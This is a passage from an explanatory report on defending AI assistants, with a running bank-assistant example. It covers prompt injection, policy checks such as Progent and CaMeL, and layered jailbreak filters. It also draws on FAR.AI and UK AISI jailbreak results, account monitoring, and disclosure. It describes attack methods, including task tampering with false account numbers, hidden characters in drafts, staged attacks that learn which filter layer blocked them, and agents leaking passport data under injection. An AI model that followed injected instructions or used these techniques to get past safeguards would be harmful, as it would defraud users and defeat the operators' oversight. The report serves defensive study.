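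Writing a policy for every possible request would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An injection could influence those updates. Progent therefore uses a logic solver, a program that can prove statements about rules, to compare each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. An update takes effect automatically only if:

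A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Here A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, so the condition means that the new policy allows no tool call that the old one didn't. An update that restricts e-mail to one recipient meets the condition, but one that adds a payment tool doesn't, so someone has to approve it. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text could still cause an update to loosen Progent's rules. The risk depends on who approves such changes, because Progent can also be set to accept them all automatically.

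Progent checks the contents of a call but, unlike CaMeL, does not track where they came from. If its rules let the bank's assistant e-mail the contractor without specifying his address, they will allow a thief's address as well as the real one. FIDES, another system, does track origins. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and checks the labels with fixed rules.

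### Rules that permit the wrong thing

A policy check is only as good as the policy it enforces. CaMeL's developers concede that users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. This makes Willison nervous because, even after two decades in application security, he finds permission systems hard to configure.

*NOMOS* (2026), for example, describes a system that turns an organisation's written policy into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, attacks on two unprotected models succeeded 46.5% and 44.1% of the time. With the checks in place, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. But injections still diverted payments to payees already known to the bank. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them. In the travel tasks, one agent e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, because no rule prohibited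 it.

Some tools are also too powerful for simple rules. A coding agent often works by running operating system commands, and one command can read, copy or delete almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a design like CaMeL to such an agent and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. In nine of ten comparisons, the defended agent's range of uncertainty overlapped with the undefended agent's. The result applies only to those adaptations, but it fits a warning from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

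### Tasks that depend on the letter

A fixed plan works when the user's request says what to do. If the customer instead writes, "Please do whatever the contractor needs," the assistant can't plan anything until it has read the letter, so the contractor, or anyone who has altered the letter, helps write the plan. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem in this area.

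They think many real tasks are like this, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect few such tasks in an e-mail assistant. The two views partly reflect different ideas of what an assistant is for. A bank can decline open-ended requests and ask the customer to choose a specific action. A company that sells a general assistant would lose more by doing so, because handling vague requests is much of what its customers pay for.

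Even a precise request can leave the assistant to get one important detail from a document it reads. When the assistant pays an invoice, a false account number in that document diverts the money without an extra tool call. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) calls this task tampering and tests it in 90 cases. It finds that checks on tools can miss the attack because the agent uses only the tools the task needs.

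The paper recommends accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. The bank could take the invoice amount from the letter but the account number only from its own verified records. This rule is stricter than checking whether a payment is allowed, and it would stop the false account number even if nobody recognised the letter as hostile. However, somebody has to verify a new contractor's account before the first payment.

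False statements can also do harm when the assistant uses no tools. If hidden text makes the assistant report that the bank has approved the contractor, the customer may hire him because of it. CaMeL's developers explicitly left this kind of attack out of their aims. The customer could learn from the labels that the claim came from the letter, but not whether it is true.

### Approval by people who click yes

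Most of these systems ask a person to decide when the rules don't settle a case. That works best when approval requests are rare and the person can recognise a bad one. In his 2023 post on the dual-model pattern, Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

If one approval request in 10,000 comes from an attack and a customer receives five requests a week, she would see an attack about once in 38 years. She would learn from every other request that approving is safe.

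Even a careful user can miss an attack, because an e-mail draft can hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Checking a message through a voice assistant is even harder. The bank could ask for approval only for a few important actions and include the relevant fact in the request, such as "This address comes from the uploaded letter, and you have never written to it." CaMeL can supply this fact because its labels record where the address came from, which an ordinary agent doesn't do.

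The user can also undermine these designs by accident. They treat whatever she types as trustworthy, so if she copies the contractor's text into the chat, the system trusts the hidden instruction as if she had written it.

### Adaptive tests and use in products

The low attack success rates for CaMeL and Progent come mostly from tests with fixed attacks, and the study of adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set a plan in advance.

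In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack, written to mislead the model that updates Progent's rules. They used three of AgentDojo's environments and repeated the test three times. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases. A ready-made attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. Shi and colleagues had earlier reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks.

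These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in several ways. The agent ran on a small open model with seven billion parameters, and in one workplace no attack succeeded even without Progent. The researchers tried only one attack template, without automated search. Its mild wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low success rate could reflect a weak attack. In the simulated bank, the adaptive attack succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the ready-made one, though the sample was small. The researchers also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls that the rules allowed, which is how payments were misdirected in the *NOMOS* tests.

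There is still reason to expect permission checks to hold up better than detectors. An attacker can defeat a detector by finding wording that it scores as harmless. Rewording doesn't get around a fixed rule about allowed recipients, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits or persuade somebody to change the rule.

In this test, the protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same approach.

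There is little public evidence that companies run complete designs such as CaMeL in their products, but individual restrictions are easier to find. In October 2025 OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, which puts much of the private data out of its reach. According to Sophos, a security company, the OpenClaw agent can run its tools in isolated containers, but users have to switch this on. Products may also require less human approval than before. A 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several subscription plans.

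### When the answer is the harm

These defences do not stop the fraudster who wants a phishing message. He is the user, so the privileged model bases its plan on what he wants. The message contains no private data, and writing it requires no tool. If the bank removes the assistant's e-mail function, he can still copy the text and send it himself.

A permission check can block only the actions that the model's output triggers in the bank's systems, and here the harmful action takes place in the fraudster's own e-mail account. To stop him earlier, the bank has to judge the text, using the model's training and classifiers that make mistakes.

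The exception is an application that can't produce free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. If its replies are also fixed, a fraudster can't get it to write anything new. A bank could handle card replacements and opening hours this way, but a customer who asks whether her loan covers a contractor's invoice needs an answer that nobody wrote in advance.

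## Combined defences in deployed systems, and the response to a bypass

Training and classifiers both make mistakes, so a bank that wants to stop a fraudster from using its model to write phishing messages will want more than one defence. It can filter his request, rely on the model to refuse, and check the answer before sending it. The extra checks help less if they fail on the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

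Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the same disguise fools all three, the second and third checks add nothing and 10% of attacks get through. The general formula covers both cases:

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

Here Mᵢ means that check i misses the attack, and the vertical bar means "given that". Developers usually measure each check on all attacks, which gives P(M₂). The formula uses P(M₂ | M₁), the miss rate on attacks that got past the first check. If the second check misses half of those and the third misses 80% of the attacks that get past both, 4% of attacks get through, which is 40 times the figure for independent checks.

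Layers can also add false positives. Three checks that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all block the same requests. An operator therefore wants checks that miss different attacks but block the same harmless requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives detection rates for two checks in a real system, one on the user's prompt and one on the model's answer. These rates allow a rough estimate of how much the checks overlap. The last column below assumes that OpenAI's overall figure counts an attack as caught if either check flags it.

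| Domain | Prompt check misses | Answer check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, from the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

On that assumption, the second cybersecurity check added very little. It missed 20% of all attacks but 77% of those the prompt check had missed. OpenAI built the test from difficult and borderline cases, so the miss rates on ordinary attacks are probably lower. A case that is hard for one check is also likely to be hard for the other.

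OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also added probes that can pause an answer while another check determines whether to block it.

Having several layers of defence can also let a developer make one of them less strict. In OpenAI's test of the model alone, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. But it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. This trade-off is worthwhile if the monitors catch the additional unsafe responses.

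### Attacks on one layer at a time

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested layered filters against an attacker who attacks them in stages. Their own pipeline of input and output classifiers had cut the success rate of three earlier attacks to 0% on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. The staged attack succeeded on 71% of the same requests without access to the pipeline's internals. A version prepared with no access to the target pipeline at all succeeded on 33%.

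Attacking in stages can take far fewer attempts than attacking every layer at once. Suppose a change to a prompt has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers, independently of the others. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs a million attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.01³). If the attacker can tell which layer blocked the attempt, and can keep the part of the prompt that already works, each layer takes about 100 attempts, and these add up to 300 instead of multiplying to a million. Real layers don't separate so neatly, but knowing which one blocked an attempt can still greatly reduce the number needed.

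The bank should therefore send the same refusal whichever check fails. Timing can also reveal which check failed, because an instant refusal suggests an input filter and an answer that stops halfway suggests an output filter. This is hard to hide in a chat application that displays answers as the model writes them. Uniform refusals also prevent honest customers from knowing which part of a request to reword.

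### FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026

A bank can't tell from published tests of single defences which company's complete system is hardest to break. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. FAR.AI's leaderboard is one attempt at such a comparison. Timm and colleagues attacked each company's complete service with the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of techniques.

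| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Total | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have taken too many resources, so the researchers screened the combinations in three stages. They first tried each one on eight requests in each of the five weapons and cyber domains. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, again requiring success on at least half. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

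About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert also did well in the domains where random search did well, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

#### What a count of zero means

A random search that fails 1,000 times can't rule out a success rate of about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of these could be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and the random search could still have found none. The expert's 500 failures make that many less plausible, but they can't rule it out.

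The researchers used automated judges to score the answers and checked the judges against human labels on 600 examples. The judges wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% mark, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros seem more reliable, because the final human review found no real jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies.

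#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average over many jailbreaks, some of them close variants of each other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower figure of $24 for the cyber domain. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably, corrected for near-duplicates. That estimate is $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. Chemistry was the cheapest domain for both vulnerable models, at $102 for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

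Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the comparison is more reliable than any single price. The estimates include only the price of the model's tokens and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. An attacker whose accounts keep getting banned would pay more.

A separate ranking from August 2026 has the same extremes. F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 the lowest score on its board, 45.20. Grok 4.5 is xAI's most capable model on that board, but the older Grok 4.3 scored higher, at 70.28. A bank that moves to a newer model therefore needs to test its defences again.

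### The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability on public benchmarks. OpenAI is unlikely to have exaggerated these failures, because they concern its own system.

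FAR.AI sent fixed messages and scored the replies, whereas AISI's testers revised their attacks and had information that real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for harmful content and the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and they could see each classifier's decision as it happened. They could therefore tell which layer had stopped them, which makes a staged attack easier.

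AISI and FAR.AI also looked for different kinds of jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team at AISI looks for universal jailbreaks that support harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. For FAR.AI, a jailbreak only had to produce harmful answers to most of 72 separate requests.

By the time OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, it had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model after this work, in the week of 13 July.

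The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for that model either. The leaderboard therefore helps identify models that fail against recycled techniques, and AISI's tests show what skilled people with inside information can do. Neither measures how long an equally skilled criminal would need without that information.

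AISI's results also weaken one argument for layered systems. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of steps, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step would need too much effort to finish. If each of 100 steps independently had a 98% chance of getting past the system, the attacker would finish only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of such tasks. But a disguise that works at one step may also work at the next, and AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks. The argument is therefore much weaker against an attacker with a truly universal jailbreak than against one who has to start again at every step.

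### Monitoring accounts after the answer is sent

Once the fraudster has his phishing message, the bank can't take it back, but it can review his other requests, including those that seemed harmless on their own. For this reason, OpenAI runs automated checks for unsafe patterns across conversations.

Several alarms on one account are much stronger evidence of abuse than one. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless requests, and an honest customer makes 50 requests in a year. If false alarms are independent, the chance that this customer triggers five or more is about 1 in 7,000. A fraudster who makes 50 attempts, most of which the classifier catches, will quickly reach five alarms. In practice false alarms cluster, because a customer who writes crime novels or works in security will trigger the same filter repeatedly, so the bank should have someone review the account before closing it.

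OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts a "coarse tool" in fields where defenders and criminals ask similar questions. An account that exceeds OpenAI's risk thresholds may get a more thorough automated review, and sometimes a human one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block requests more strictly, ask the user to apply for vetted access, remove certain capabilities, or suspend the account.

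A bank that uses OpenAI's model sends all its customers' requests through one OpenAI account, so a ban caused by one fraudster could cut off every customer. OpenAI lets businesses attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can act against the person responsible. The bank should keep each customer's identifier the same across requests, or the fraudster's requests will look like they came from many people.

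After an indirect prompt injection, the account in the logs belongs to the victim, not the attacker. The bank should therefore search other customers' uploads for the same letter, remove any stored copies, and check whether the assistant saved the letter's instruction in its notes.

#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. It does little against an attack that works on the first attempt, but it slows down automated searches. The first stage of FAR.AI's random search tested 1,000 combinations on 40 requests each, for a total of 40,000 requests per model. At a limit of 100 requests a day, this would take one account 400 days, though an attacker with 400 accounts could finish in a day.

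The limit should count failed and suspicious requests separately from ordinary use. A customer with many questions about a home loan shouldn't lose access because fraudsters also send many messages. A limit on flagged requests would barely affect her, but it would interrupt an attacker who tries many prompts, most of which fail.

#### Privacy costs

The bank can only connect requests over weeks if it stores them or some record of what they contained. Conversations with its assistant include balances, debts and sometimes the reason a customer needs money. This makes the logs worth stealing, and anyone who reviews an alarm may read details that have nothing to do with an attack.

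False positives cause much of the loss of privacy from human review, because reviewers may open ten harmless conversations for every attack they find. A classifier with fewer false positives therefore also protects privacy.

The bank can limit the intrusion on privacy by storing risk scores for most conversations, deleting the full text after a short period, and letting staff see only the flagged part first. But this makes some attacks harder to reconstruct. If the bank learns of a new jailbreak in June and has deleted the text from May, it can't check whether anyone used it in May. Monitoring for fraud therefore needs a stated purpose and a time limit, both set before an incident creates pressure to keep everything.

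### Retraining on newly found attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes that developers should prepare to block new jailbreaks soon after seeing a few examples, since no defence stops every attack in advance. Software generates variants of each new jailbreak, and the developer trains a filter on them, because a filter that learns only the original wording will miss reworded versions.

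OpenAI describes such a repair from its pre-launch testing. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, which fell to zero after further changes to the safeguards.

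The fall from 83% to 10% shows how much the other layers contributed after the model had failed to resist the attack. The zero result is narrower evidence because it covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. A proper retest would let the attacker adapt to the fix. AISI was also finding other universal jailbreaks in the same system during this period.

Repairs can also go wrong in deployment. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying the final result, according to The Decoder. A retrained filter may also block more legitimate work, as Anthropic's did after the June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5. Each repair therefore needs to be tested on harmless requests as well as on the attack.

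Fixing a jailbreak quickly helps more when the attacker needs it for longer. OpenAI expects somebody trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated help with problems, so a ban or a fix in the second week could still stop them. A fraudster can copy a phishing message in a minute and use it for months, so a bank gains more from warning customers and watching for suspicious payments than from a quick fix.

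A bank that rents its model from a provider can't retrain the provider's classifiers, but it can change its own filters and turn off a tool on the day it finds a bypass. It should know in advance whom to contact at the provider and which staff are authorised to take the assistant offline.

### Bounties and disclosure

Developers learn about some jailbreaks only if the people who find them report them, and bug bounties pay for such reports. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could make GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biology safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Partial results could earn smaller awards.

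The bounty covered only Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding product, not the ChatGPT website or direct API access. Applicants needed experience in AI testing, security or biosecurity. An unclaimed prize would therefore be little evidence that a determined amateur using the API would fail, or that no jailbreak could get answers to just two of the questions.

Private testing gives developers more control over who learns of a weakness. Four outside organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month before launch, with inside information similar to AISI's. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before release. AISI's results from the same period suggest that a developer should not rely on one group of testers, however much access they have.

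Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the supplier privately and publish once a fix is ready, as happened with EchoLeak. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published work on how far this practice can be adapted to AI safeguards. It suits jailbreaks imperfectly, because attackers can try close variants of a blocked jailbreak, and the same technique may work on a competitor's unpatched model.

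For the same reason, a researcher may need to inform several companies before publishing. Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted version of their report in advance and removed operational details from the public one. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version. This keeps working attacks away from casual readers, but most outsiders can't check the individual findings. A jailbreak's severity, on scales such as Anthropic's, should influence how much a researcher publishes and how quickly the developer must respond.

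### Attackers who change account or provider

A banned fraudster can open another account, use a stolen one, or pay somebody for access. The bank can prevent this more easily than most operators because it checks customers' identities before opening an account. If a public chatbot asks only for an e-mail address, a banned user can keep returning with new addresses. The operator can look for shared payment details, devices or wording, but each check requires more data about honest users and can wrongly link people who share a household or an office.

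An attacker blocked by one provider often finds it easier to switch to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the whole field's security depends heavily on its weakest capable models, since an attacker refused by one can try the others. A fraudster banned by OpenAI can still turn to xAI. Providers could share information about dangerous users, but a false alarm at one company could then lock an innocent person out of several.

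Which provider is weakest also depends on the attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's tests of newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, did worst at 94.3%. In FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, however, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had been one of the two vulnerable models. A bank choosing a model to read contractors' letters should give more weight to prompt injection tests than to jailbreak tests.

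Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is a reason to limit repeated attempts. But nobody can enforce such a limit on an open model, because an attacker can download it and run it on their own computer, with no provider to notice the attempts and no account to suspend.
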